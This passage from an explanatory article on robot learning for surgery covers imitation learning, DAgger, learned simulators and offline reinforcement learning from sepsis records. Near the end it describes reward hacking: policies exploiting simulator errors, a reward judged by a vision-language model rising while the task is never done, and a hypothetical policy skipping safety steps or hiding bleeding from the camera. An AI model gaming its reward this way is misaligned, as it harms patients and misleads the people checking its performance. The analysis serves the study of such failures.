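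Robot movements are also harder to copy than button presses in a game. A policy can match the demonstrator's button presses exactly, but a movement measured in millimetres is always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that seem harmless. For example, if each deviation grows by 5% per step, an error of 0.1 mm becomes about 13 mm after 100 steps.

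If the system may be unstable, so that deviations grow on their own, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out this growth. In other systems, more sophisticated policies can reduce it. Plain cloning can also avoid it if the demonstrations are spread out enough, which roughly means that they cover both the usual path and the area around it. This gives a theoretical reason to record demonstrations that start from slightly wrong positions, as the developers of SRT-H did.

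Surgical robots meet some of these conditions better than others. Most surgical policies use one network throughout a task, and an operation scored only as a success or failure has a fixed maximum reward. But surgeons use information that the policies lack, such as earlier scans or their memory of the last few minutes. The rabbit policy, for example, has a very short memory.

Surgeons also don't act the same way each time. When demonstrators vary like this, Foster and colleagues' bound on the loss can shrink as slowly as 1/√n with n demonstrations, so halving the loss may take four times as many instead of twice as many.

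The warning about exponential growth probably applies most strongly when the robot touches tissue. A robot arm in open space stays where its controller puts it, so a small deviation usually remains small. But tissue that starts to slip from a gripper can slip further with every pull, and a small tear can widen.

### Training on the robot's own mistakes

To get demonstrations from the right situations, Ross and colleagues developed dataset aggregation, or DAgger. It works as follows:

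1. An expert performs the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task. For each situation it reaches, the expert provides the action that the policy should have taken.
3. The program adds these corrected examples to all the earlier data and trains a new policy.
4. The expert and the program repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

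The expert can share control during step 2. In round i, the expert's action then controls the machine with probability βᵢ, and the policy's action controls it otherwise. This probability is 1 in the first round and might halve in each later round. Sharing control prevents a poor early policy from filling the dataset with situations that a better policy would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, with a person providing the correct steering. The track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. With ordinary cloning, extra laps of demonstration didn't reduce falls, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after 15. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples.

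In the second test of DAgger, the policy learned to play Super Mario Bros. from a planning program that could look ahead in the game. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy sometimes jumped too late and got stuck against the obstacle, because no demonstration began in that position. DAgger added these stuck positions to the dataset, along with the planner's way out. A skilled surgeon's recordings can have the same fault, since they contain few examples of how to get out of trouble.

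### Why surgeons take over instead of labelling

Labelling is easy when the action is one steering value or a choice of buttons. A surgical robot may need a position, a rotation and a jaw opening for each instrument 30 times a second, so 30 seconds of surgery would require 900 such labels. A surgeon can't provide them by looking at a video and estimating distances in millimetres, because surgeons normally find the right movement by making it and watching how the tissue responds.

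Even rough human descriptions of a robot's movement are unreliable. In *RT-H*, Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained a robot on kitchen tasks and wanted a label such as "move arm forward" for each moment of the recordings. People often marked the change from one movement to the next at the wrong time, or misjudged the direction because of the camera angle, so the researchers had a program generate the labels from the robot's recorded motion instead.

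DAgger in its original form also leaves the faulty policy in control while the expert supplies labels. During surgery on a patient, this would let the policy's mistakes happen. In many later versions, a person watches and takes over when the policy is about to fail, and the computer records the person's movements as new demonstrations. In others, the system calls for help when the policy's estimated uncertainty is high. The expert then doesn't have to watch constantly, but the policy can still make mistakes when its estimated uncertainty is low.

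Training on human takeovers doesn't always improve a policy. Belkhale and colleagues tested RT-2, an existing vision-language-action model, on eight difficult kitchen tasks, and it succeeded in 25% of attempts. They then collected 30 corrected attempts for each task, in which a person took over by teleoperation, and trained the model further on these. Its success rate fell to 13%. The researchers suspect that they had too little data, that one round of correction wasn't enough, and that the person's movements differed too much from those in the original training data.

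Spoken or typed corrections worked better in the same study. The RT-H model first predicts a phrase such as "move arm forward" and then turns it into a movement. When a person replaced the phrase, the model still generated the movement, so the corrected motion resembled movements it had already learned. Training on the corrected phrases raised RT-H's success rate and put it about 50 percentage points ahead of the corrected RT-2.

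But corrections can also teach a model new mistakes, because they are training data too. RT-H got worse on one of the eight tasks. It often grasped an oatmeal packet correctly but then kept predicting "close gripper", perhaps because that phrase was too common in the corrections.

### Corrective data for counting sponges

Surgical teams count sponges before closing a wound because one left in the body can cause serious harm. In *SurgeCount*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to separate three tangled sponges and place them one at a time in numbered slots. They used low-cost arms on a table, with red ink on the sponges and no tissue.

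In their version of DAgger, the researchers ran the current policy until it began to fail. An operator then took over by teleoperation and guided the robot back to a position from which it could continue. They discarded the policy's failed movements, because cloning would have taught it to repeat them. They then added the recorded recovery to the original demonstrations and trained the same network further.

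The robot still failed at many individual grasps. It grasped a sponge's marker thread in 37 of 69 attempts when the thread was visible, but in only 17 of 52 when the other arm first had to lift the sponge to expose it. Even so, it placed 47 of 60 sponges correctly and completed 12 of 20 full counts. The best of four policies that ran without separate steps placed 27 sponges correctly and completed three counts.

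Most of that advantage probably came from checking and retrying. The robot stopped after each short skill, and a vision-language model compared the camera images with written rules before choosing the next one. After a failed grasp, the robot released whatever it held and tried again. If each attempt has a 54% chance of success, three independent attempts have about a 90% chance of at least one success. The robot placed only 29 sponges correctly when it used shorter rules that left out much of the guidance on checking and recovery.

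Kim, Zhang and colleagues trained all five methods on the same data, including the recoveries, so the comparison doesn't show how much the corrective data helped. To measure this, they would have to train the same policy without the recoveries, or with an equal number of ordinary demonstrations in their place.

Retrying was also easier in this test than it is in surgery, because a sponge dropped back into the tray is undamaged, while tissue torn by a failed grasp is harder to grasp again. The vision-language model took almost nine seconds on average to choose the next skill, which is acceptable for counting sponges but too slow when a vessel is bleeding.

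### When the tissue is new

A policy can also fail because the scene is unfamiliar from the start, even if it has made no earlier mistake. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters in use. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *SurgVIL*, using a da Vinci research robot that had to pick up a needle. They trained ACT, the policy from the suturing tests, on different sets of demonstrations and tested each version 20 times on each material.

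| Training demonstrations | Successes on suture pad | Successes on pig liver and gallbladder | Successes on chicken breast with fake blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 on a suture pad | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 on a suture pad | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| 500 on a suture pad and 500 from videos | 17 | 10 | 4 |
| The same 1,000, with every movement in the videos set to zero | 16 | 2 | 2 |

The suture-pad demonstrations included the robot's exact movements and images from the endoscope and a camera on the instrument. Chen and colleagues varied the lighting and the positions of the pad, needle and instrument, but none of the demonstrations used real tissue. Doubling the number of these demonstrations did not improve results on pig tissue. More corrections recorded on the pad would probably have had the same limitation.

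The video demonstrations came mainly from two public collections of surgical videos made with da Vinci robots. The videos included no record of the robot's movements and no images from a camera on the instrument. A program estimated the movements by adjusting a computer model of the instrument until it matched the picture. In a separate test, the program's position estimates were off by an average of 6.3 mm.

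The estimated movements still helped. With the same videos but no movement information, the policy succeeded only twice on pig tissue (last row of the table). The benefit from such inaccurate estimates seems to conflict with the rabbit study, in which much smaller depth errors prevented most lifts in simulation. One likely explanation is that the ACT policy learned the grasp from 500 accurate demonstrations and learned from the videos roughly how to approach a needle on real tissue.

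The pig tissue in the test looked similar to the scenes in the videos. The policy succeeded only four times on chicken breast with fake blood, which resembled neither part of the training data. The videos made more kinds of scenes familiar to the robot, but it was still unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

The pattern was similar when the robot had to cut a duct or artery between clips. With 700 demonstrations on an artificial gallbladder, ACT succeeded in three of 20 attempts on normal pig tissue. With 700 video demonstrations added, it succeeded in 14. These videos came from the ImitateCholec recordings of pig gallbladders used to train SRT-H, so the policy had seen very similar tissue. On gallbladders where the duct and artery had switched places or were not fully exposed, adding the videos raised the number of successes from three to 10.

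Some of these failures would be dangerous in an operation. For example, policies trained only on artificial material sometimes approached the wrong tube. Policies also trained on the added videos did this less often, but the best policy still failed in half its attempts on the unusual tissue.

### Rare events and misleading clues

Recordings of ordinary operations contain few complications. If a complication occurs in one operation in 200, a collection of 100 operations has about a 61% chance of containing no example of it. Even one example has little influence, because the cloning objective gives every moment the same weight. Ten seconds of bleeding make up only one part in 36,000 of 100 one-hour recordings, so a policy could respond to the bleeding entirely wrongly and still have an excellent score.

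Researchers can stage some complications on artificial or animal tissue, and they can give rare recordings more weight in training. But extra weight on one example mostly teaches the policy to handle that example. To learn how to respond to bleeding in general, the policy needs examples of bleeding from different vessels and at different rates.

A policy can also learn to rely on a clue that accompanies the right action but isn't the reason for it. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). For example, a car might have a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy cloned from recordings of this car may learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian in the road. When it drives by itself, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the policy never starts braking.

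The rabbit policy that kept closing its jaws because they were already closing had the same fault. Surgical images contain many other such clues. For example, smoke appears just after a surgeon switches on a heated instrument, so a policy might learn to keep the instrument on when there is smoke.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem, because the clue is present in every recording. Removing the clue from the input can help, as the rabbit researchers found, but someone has to notice it first. De Haan and colleagues trained a policy to work with different subsets of its inputs, then used expert advice or trial runs to find a subset that worked. DAgger can also expose a misleading clue. When the car approaches a pedestrian with the light off, the expert still labels the example "brake", which contradicts the rule the policy had learned.

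### Using skill grades

Cloning treats every demonstrator as equally worth copying. Foster and colleagues' guarantee, for instance, compares the policy with its demonstrator and doesn't require the demonstrator to be any good. With skill grades such as OSATS marks, a program could distinguish between good and bad demonstrations. One way is to put a weight on each recorded moment:

L_w(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ‖π(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

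To filter the data, the programmer sets the weight w to 1 for demonstrations above a certain grade and to 0 for the rest. A gradual weighting might instead count a demonstration graded 5 three times as heavily as one graded 3. This keeps more of the data, which is useful when demonstrations are scarce.

Examiners can also rank attempts without giving marks. A program then learns a score s for each attempt, such that the probability that an examiner prefers attempt A to attempt B is

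1 / (1 + exp(−[s(A) − s(B)]))

If A scores one point higher than B, the examiner should prefer A about 73% of the time. Researchers can use the learned score to choose demonstrations or to provide a reward for reinforcement learning. A policy trained on that reward can in principle outperform its best demonstrator, but it may also find movements that score well without being good.

A grade for a whole attempt doesn't show which movements were bad. A trainee might get a low mark for tissue handling because of two rough pulls in an otherwise good operation. If the program removes the entire attempt, it also loses the good movements and perhaps a useful recovery. When the robot began to fail, the sponge-counting researchers kept only the operator's recovery from that attempt.

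There is little evidence yet on how using skill grades affects surgical robot learning. Chen and colleagues gave the video demonstrations half the weight of the suture-pad ones because the movement data from the videos was less accurate, not because the surgeons were less skilled. Other groups have removed failed attempts or recordings with poor sensor data. None of the surgical experiments described here compared the same policy trained with and without skill grades. Such a comparison would have to measure performance on tissue, because a policy trained on a smaller, more uniform set of expert recordings could predict those recordings better but recover less well from its own mistakes.

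## Can demonstrations and outcomes be used together?

Researchers combine demonstrations with outcomes because a policy that only copies its demonstrator can't discover a better method, while one that starts with random trials wastes most of them. In surgical robotics, they usually begin with demonstrations and then let the policy practise. In intensive care, hospital records already include both the treatments doctors chose, which serve as demonstrations, and what happened to the patients.

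### Demonstrations that guide exploration

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Efficient Exploration for Task Automation of Surgical Robot*, used demonstrations to steer the policy towards actions worth trying when only success earns a reward. Their method, DEX, replaces the reward r at each step with

r − α · d(a, aᵉ)

Here a is the policy's action, aᵉ is the action the demonstrator would have taken, and d is the distance between them. The weight α, set to 5, determines how much that distance counts. The policy still earns the reward for success, so it can depart from the demonstrations if doing so increases that reward enough.

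Early in training, the policy often reaches situations that no demonstration covers. DEX then finds the five most similar situations in a sample of the demonstrations and averages the actions taken there, weighting each by exp(−distance). Suppose it used only two situations, one at distance 1 where the instrument moved 2 mm and one at distance 2 where it moved 4 mm. The estimate of aᵉ would be about 2.5 mm, closer to the action from the more similar situation.

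The penalty also applies to the critic's estimates of future reward. Critics tend to overrate actions that the policy has rarely tried, which can draw the policy away from the demonstrator's better actions. Guiding the policy alone raised the average score by 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1, and guiding the critic as well raised it by 0.39.

Huang and colleagues compared DEX with other methods on ten tasks in the SurRoL simulator, using 100 demonstrations per task. These are the scores after 100,000 steps of training:

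| Tasks | Reinforcement learning alone (DDPG) | Behaviour cloning alone | DEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks with the camera | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four tasks with one instrument | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Two tasks with two instruments | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Combining the two made a large difference on hard tasks but little on easy ones. It also took fewer demonstrations than cloning. On the instrument tasks, DEX scored 0.50 with 25 demonstrations, while cloning scored 0.22 with 100.

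The researchers then ran the policies on a da Vinci research robot, with 20 attempts per task. DEX retrieved gauze 18 times and moved a block between pegs 15 times, while the cloned policy failed every attempt at both tasks. The gap was much smaller for picking up a needle, where DEX succeeded 19 times and the cloned policy 17. The cloned policy had scored only 0.21 on that task in simulation. The real test may have been easier, but the policies had also trained for longer by then.

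These results don't show how much a surgeon's demonstrations would help, because a script produced all the demonstrations. The policies also received the positions of objects instead of camera images, and none of the tasks involved tissue. In *Human-in-the-loop Embodied Intelligence with Interactive Simulation Environment for Surgical Robot Learning*, Long, Wei and colleagues (2023) added hand controllers to SurRoL so that people could record demonstrations for reinforcement learning. They compared the human demonstrations with scripted ones and reported promising results for learning efficiency.

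### Inferring the reward

In LapGym, a programmer chose the weights that determine how much each feature of a step adds to the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the weights from demonstrations. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used it to train policies in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). They assumed the demonstrator was maximising a reward of the form w₁ψ₁ + … + wₖψₖ, where the features ψ are known and the weights w are not. For surgery, the features might include tissue tension and the time taken.

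Let μ(π) be the list of average discounted totals of each feature when policy π acts, and μ_E the same list for the demonstrator. The method works as follows:

1. The program calculates μ_E from the demonstrations.
2. It looks for the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. It trains a new policy by reinforcement learning on the reward with those weights.
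4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the widest margin is no more than a small number ε.

At that point, some mixture of the policies has feature totals within ε of the demonstrator's. If the true weights, taken as a vector, have a length of at most 1, then

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ε

so the mixture scores almost exactly as well as the demonstrator on the true reward, even though the program may never have found the true weights. In a driving simulation, Abbeel and Ng reproduced several driving styles from about two minutes of demonstration each.

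The guarantee depends on the list of features. If distance from an artery isn't on it, a policy can match the surgeon's tension and speed while passing much closer to the artery. The inferred weights can also be wrong, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any demonstration, since it makes every action equally good. Step 3 requires many trials, so the method still needs a simulator or a robot that can fail safely.

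### Practice on a real robot

In 2025 and 2026, several groups used reinforcement learning on real tasks to improve robots that had learned by imitation. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The robot attempts a task, a person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator can take over to correct mistakes. A second network then learns to predict how many more steps the robot will need to finish.

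These predictions show which actions helped. Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the network predicts 200 more steps. Fifty steps later, it predicts 120. The robot is 80 steps closer to finishing after 50 steps, so those actions were 30 steps better than expected. The program labels actions as better or worse than expected, then trains the policy on all of them with the label as an extra input, so the policy can learn from bad attempts too. In use, the policy receives the "better" label and produces the kind of action that went with it.

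Amin and colleagues report that on some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These results come from the company's account of its own model.

Other groups leave the imitation-trained policy unchanged and train a small addition to it. The robot then carries out

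a = a_base + a_correction

where a_base comes from the original policy and reinforcement learning adjusts only a_correction. *Policy Decorator*, one of the earlier methods that *Res-HIL* (2026) reviews, also limits the size of the correction, which keeps the robot close to the movements it learned by imitation.

A person can show where such corrections are needed. Singh and Tokekar (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, recorded a small number of human corrections on a robot arm with seven joints. The program learned when to activate the correction from the situations just before a person stepped in. It learned which directions to explore from the person's movements, where two or three combinations of joint movements accounted for at least 96% of the squared size of the corrections. The robot then tried variations within those combinations and kept those that brought higher reward.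 Average success on three precision tasks rose from 33.3% to 75.0%.

Copying human takeovers made the kitchen robot in Belkhale and colleagues' experiment perform worse. Singh and Tokekar's robot didn't have to copy the person's movement, so an imprecise correction could still point it in a useful direction. *ReF-HIL* (2026) also combines corrections with a reward. The robot starts with 20 successful demonstrations, then practises while a person corrects it with a hand-held controller. The five test tasks include handling deformable objects.

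None of these robots operated on tissue, and no published study appears to have used reinforcement learning on real surgical tissue to improve an imitation-trained policy. The policies in the Hong Kong pig test did all their trial and error in a simulator. While a factory robot can practise on a new box after each failure, a surgical robot practising cuts needs fresh tissue for every attempt and someone to judge whether each cut was good. Tasks that leave the tissue intact, such as grasping and gentle retraction, are more plausible starting points.

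### Simulators learned from surgical recordings

Researchers could avoid some of that cost with a learned simulator, also called a world model. In a physics simulator, programmers write rules for how tissue stretches. A learned simulator is a neural network trained on recordings of real operations and exercises to predict what the camera will show after an action.

In 2026, Nelson and colleagues trained such a model, Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator, on the Open-H collection. They started from an Nvidia video model already trained on general videos. During further training, the network received one image from a surgical recording, the next 12 recorded instrument movements and a noisy version of the next 12 images, and learned to remove the noise. After training, it generates video from pure noise, much as a diffusion policy generates a movement.

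The model generates 12 images at a time, covering about 1.2 seconds. For a longer video, it starts each new set from the last image it generated, so its errors can accumulate. If a policy chooses the movements, it responds to the generated images as though they came from a real camera, and the policy and simulator can run a complete attempt without a robot. The training data came from 32 collections and nine kinds of robot, and half the training time was spent on operations performed with CMR Surgical's robots.

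To measure accuracy, the researchers replayed recorded movements and compared the generated video with the real one over 72 frames (about seven seconds). The generated video stayed close to the real one for benchtop exercises but was less accurate for tissue. This comparison doesn't show whether the model is reliable when a policy chooses new movements, for which no real video exists. The measures also compare whole images, so a needle a few millimetres out of place barely affects them. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge both limits and haven't yet tested this model with a policy in control.

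#### Comparing its results with real attempts

Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, ran that kind of test on an earlier model for a single robot. They tested three policies, each half-trained and fully trained, on four suturing tasks. Every policy made ten real attempts at each task. The simulator then started from the first image of each real attempt and generated the rest of the attempt three times.

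The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. It ranged from 0.84 for tying a knot to 0.47 for handing the needle from one gripper to the other. The simulator also overestimated success rates by an average of 14 percentage points. In some of its videos, for example, the needle snapped into a gripper that had missed it.

Much of this optimism comes from the recordings. Researchers mostly save successful demonstrations, so the network has few examples of what happens after a bad grasp. When Zbinden and colleagues left failed attempts out of the training data, the overestimate rose from 14 to 32.5 points. Nelson and colleagues' larger collection also consists mostly of successes. *VLAW* (2026) identifies this optimism as a weakness of learned simulators in general robotics, along with poor predictions when there is frequent contact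 or a deformable object, both of which are very common in surgery.

A version of SRT-H that used only the endoscope succeeded in seven of nine attempts on pig gallbladders with the real robot, and the simulator predicted eight successes. This agreement is limited evidence that the simulator is accurate, because a simulator that predicted success every time would have been wrong about only two of the nine attempts.

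Learned simulators are still useful for deciding what to test next, especially since prediction error is a poor guide. While developing GR00T-H, Nelson and colleagues used the earlier simulator to choose which versions to test on the robot. If a simulator overrates all versions by about the same amount, it can still rank them correctly.

#### Producing training data

A learned simulator can also generate demonstrations. *Cosmos-H-Surgical* (2025) uses a video model to generate a video of a task, such as passing a needle from one gripper to the other, from an image and a written description of the task. A second network estimates the movements between two images 16 frames apart. The pairs of images and estimated movements serve as extra training data for a policy.

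Mistakes in the video then become mistakes in the demonstrations. In a test of the system, a video model without surgical training showed the wrong instrument, and one trained on broad categories of action showed the start of a tissue puncture when it should have shown something else. *SurgCast* (2026) first predicts a skeleton of each instrument and uses it to guide the video, to keep the instruments consistent with the commands. *Surgical WAM* (2026) uses a single network to predict both the future images and the robot's movements, so it doesn't need a second network to recover the movements from the video.

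#### Exploiting errors

Training a policy inside a learned simulator is riskier than using the simulator to compare finished policies, because reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores well. Suppose policy A grasps a needle squarely and succeeds 70% of the time in reality. The simulator wrongly shows a tenth of policy A's failures as successes, so the policy scores 73%. Policy B grasps at an angle and succeeds 40% of the time in reality, but the simulator shows the needle snapping into the gripper in nine out of ten of its failures. Policy B therefore scores 94%, so training will favour it over policy A.

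The program that assigns the reward can make this worse. Many researchers use a vision-language model to judge from the generated video whether the attempt succeeded. In an experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy was trained to assemble parts with only such a model's judgements as its reward. Its score rose throughout training, but it never completed the task. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) describes how an inaccurate video and a wrong judgement can together lead to a reward for an action that would fail in reality. To catch such cases, its method lowers the reward when the model's judgements disagree with each other.

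Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, used two other precautions. They started many simulated attempts close to a difficult moment, such as a grasp the policy had failed, so that errors had less time to accumulate. After the policy improved, they also collected new attempts from it and retrained the simulator on them, so that the training data better matched what the policy now did, much as DAgger does for imitation. The tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, in place of the real world. A policy trained by imitation on one demonstration per task succeeded 40.5% of the time on average. The full method raised this to 69.5%, while an earlier method without these precautions reached 50.9% and brought no improvement on the longest tasks.

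Training in a learned simulator has also worked on a real robot. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, compared it with imitation and with training in a physics simulator. The robot put a toy eggplant in a basket in 78% of attempts after training in the learned simulator, compared with 40% for the physics simulator and 8% for imitation alone. The physics simulator did better at closing a drawer, 74% to 62%. The learned simulator's gains may not carry over to surgery, because tissue that tears or bleeds is much harder to predict than an eggplant that stays in one piece.

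### Learning from patient records

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from recorded actions and their outcomes, without new trials. The best-known example concerns sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which blood pressure can fall dangerously. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, but they often disagree about how much of each to use.

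In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a policy on about 17,000 intensive-care admissions in Boston. They divided each patient's record into four-hour steps and used measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results to sort the patients' conditions into 750 groups. At each step, the policy could choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward was 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The program used the records to estimate how patients in each group tended to change after each dose combination, then calculated which choices led to the highest expected reward.

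Komorowski and colleagues' system, the AI Clinician, recommended less fluid and more vasopressor on average than the doctors had given. In records from other US hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. The researchers also estimated that its policy was better than the doctors'.

#### Estimating the value of an untried policy

Nobody had followed the AI Clinician's recommendations, so the researchers had to estimate the results from patients treated by doctors. This is called off-policy evaluation. A common method gives each record i a weight:

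wᵢ = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | oₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | oₜ)

For each decision, the program divides the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded treatment by the doctors' probability of choosing it. It multiplies these ratios together (Π) to get the patient's weight, wᵢ. It then estimates the new policy's value as the weighted average outcome, Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where Rᵢ is the reward for patient i.

Suppose the new policy always makes a definite choice, and doctors agree with it half the time at each of five decisions. The chance that a patient's record matches the policy at all five is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 32. Each matching record gets a weight of 32 and the others get zero, so only about 100 of 3,200 patients' records count.

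This gets much worse as the number of decisions grows. The AI Clinician's data covered up to 72 hours per patient, or 18 four-hour steps. If agreement at each step were 50%, only about one record in 262,000 would match at all 18 steps. Even with 90% agreement at each step, only 15% of records would.

Policies that choose partly at random produce unequal weights instead of zeros, but a few records can still dominate. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². If one patient has a weight of 50 and fifty others have a weight of 1 each, the 51 records are about as informative as four equally weighted ones, and the estimate depends mostly on whether that one patient survived.

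#### What the records can't show

In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) raised this problem of sample size and asked whether the program had access to everything that influenced the doctors' decisions. If it didn't, a useful drug can look harmful. Suppose 1,000 patients look pale and confused, but their doctors don't record this, and 50% of them die. Another 1,000 look well, and 10% of them die. The drug has no effect, but doctors give it to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Of the 1,000 patients who receive the drug, 420 die, compared with 180 of the 1,000 who don't. A program trained only on the records would estimate that the drug more than doubles the risk of death.

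More records of the same kind would only reinforce the program's wrong answer. The low mortality among patients who received the AI Clinician's preferred doses may have a similar cause, since doctors often give unusual doses to patients who don't respond to the usual ones.

Gottesman and colleagues also asked whether a learned policy would behave as intended with new patients. To address this question, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, examined the treatments the policy recommended for individual patients and disputed the claim that it had learned the best strategy. Averaging over patients can hide dangerous recommendations, and so can dividing treatment into four-hour steps, because a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within a single step.

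Rare treatments cause another problem. If only three similar patients received a very high dose and all three survived, a program may rate that dose above a common one with a 90% survival rate. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used method of offline reinforcement learning, counters this by adding a penalty during training:

β · ( E[Q(o, a) for actions the policy prefers] − E[Q(o, a) for actions in the records] )

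Q(o, a) is the expected future reward after action a, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Training minimizes this quantity, which lowers the estimates for actions that the policy tends to choose but the records seldom contain. *SutureFormer* (2026) uses this method on surgical recordings to predict the path of motion in the camera image. The penalty makes the policy less likely to choose rare actions, but it can't correct for information missing from the records.

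#### Vasopressin and the need for a trial

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, published in *JAMA* in 2025, addressed the narrower question of when doctors should add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients already receiving the vasopressor norepinephrine. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues derived a rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and checked it on 10,217 patients from 227 US hospitals. The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of these patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin earlier than doctors had, when patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine.

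After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors had acted in line with the rule. For a patient with a 30% risk of death, this would mean a risk of about 26%. The estimate is in one respect more credible than the AI Clinician's, because doctors start vasopressin only once and no later decisions have to match the rule. But the study was retrospective, and an unrecorded sign of severity could have influenced both the decision to start the drug and the patient's survival.

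An earlier randomised trial gives a reason for caution. In *Vasopressin versus Norepinephrine Infusion in Patients with Septic Shock*, Russell, Walley and colleagues (2008) assigned 778 patients to either vasopressin or more norepinephrine on top of their existing treatment. After 28 days, 35.4% of the vasopressin group and 39.3% of the norepinephrine group had died, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial didn't test the 2025 rule, which also depends on when the patient gets the drug, so both results can be right.

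No randomised trial of the AI Clinician or the vasopressin rule appears to have reported results. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Guangyu Wang and colleagues, 2023) prospectively tested a policy of this kind, using it to guide insulin doses for 16 hospital patients. Their average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, with no severe episodes of low blood sugar. The trial had no control group, so it doesn't show that the policy did better than a doctor would have. But glucose responds within hours, so a harmful dose is much easier to notice than in a study of survival.

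### What remains untested

| | What it needs | What researchers can check in advance | What remains unknown until a patient is treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations followed by practice | Demonstrations, a reward, and a simulator or robot that can safely fail | Success on objects, removed tissue and animals | Whether the reward accounts for the injuries that matter in people |
| Learned simulator | Recordings of video and movement, including failures | Whether its predictions match real attempts on the bench and on animal tissue | How the policy handles anatomy and complications missing from the recordings |
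| Patient records | Thousands of records that include whatever influenced the doctors' choices | Estimated outcomes, based on patients whose doctors made similar choices | Whether following the policy causes better outcomes |

Surgical researchers can't simply borrow the weighting method used for drug doses. A robot that chooses ten movements a second makes 100 decisions in a ten-second grasp. If a recorded surgeon made nearly the same movement as the new policy 95% of the time, only about 0.6% of recordings would match throughout. Researchers therefore have to test the policy by letting it act, in a simulator or on real material. They can do much of this testing on removed tissue and in animals, where a torn vessel is visible at once. Animal models of sepsis, however, have a poor record of predicting which treatments work in people, so the first convincing test of a dosing policy comes when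 doctors use it on patients.

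## Is copying a surgeon safer than pursuing an outcome?

The main argument for copying is that a reward only partly describes what a surgeon wants. Reinforcement learning favors the actions that score highest, and these may include harmful ones the programmer never thought to forbid. A policy that copies surgeons has no score to raise, so it tends to stay close to actions people have taken. But surgeons sometimes injure patients too, and a policy that copies them has little data to guide it in situations nobody has demonstrated.

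### A reward for quick, bloodless surgery

Suppose a programmer trains a policy to remove gallbladders in a detailed simulator. Quick operations with little bleeding usually go well, so the reward is

R = −T − 0.5B

where T is the duration in minutes and B is the blood visible to the camera, in millilitres. A careful operation that takes 50 minutes, with 40 ml of visible blood, scores −70.

The policy has easier ways to raise its score than operating more skilfully. It could skip the critical view of safety, the step that shows which duct and artery to cut. If this saves 12 minutes, the score rises to −58. The policy could also press gauze over a bleeding vessel or turn the camera away. If that reduces the visible blood to 10 ml, the score is −55, although the patient loses as much blood as before.

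When the programmer notices the gauze, she adds a penalty for covering a bleeding point. The policy may then learn to burn the tissue heavily, which stops the bleeding but can cause bile duct damage that shows only days later. If she penalises long burns, the policy may learn to make many short ones. Each penalty discourages a behaviour that somebody noticed, and further training favours whichever remaining behaviour scores best.

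She could penalise the injury itself, but injuries are rare, so the penalty has to be very large. If skipping the critical view raises the risk of a bile duct injury from 0.2% to 0.7%, the penalty must exceed 2,400 points to outweigh the 12 points gained by saving time. If the simulator records only injuries visible when the operation ends, no penalty will discourage those that appear later.

Simplifying a reward can also change which action scores best. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the example of a cleaning robot and three rooms, worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points to its owner. If the reward counts every room as 1, the robot will clean the first two rather than the third alone, although the third is worth more than both together. A surgical reward that counted all injuries equally would likewise score one cut bile duct better than two scratches on the liver.

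### Reward hacking in practice

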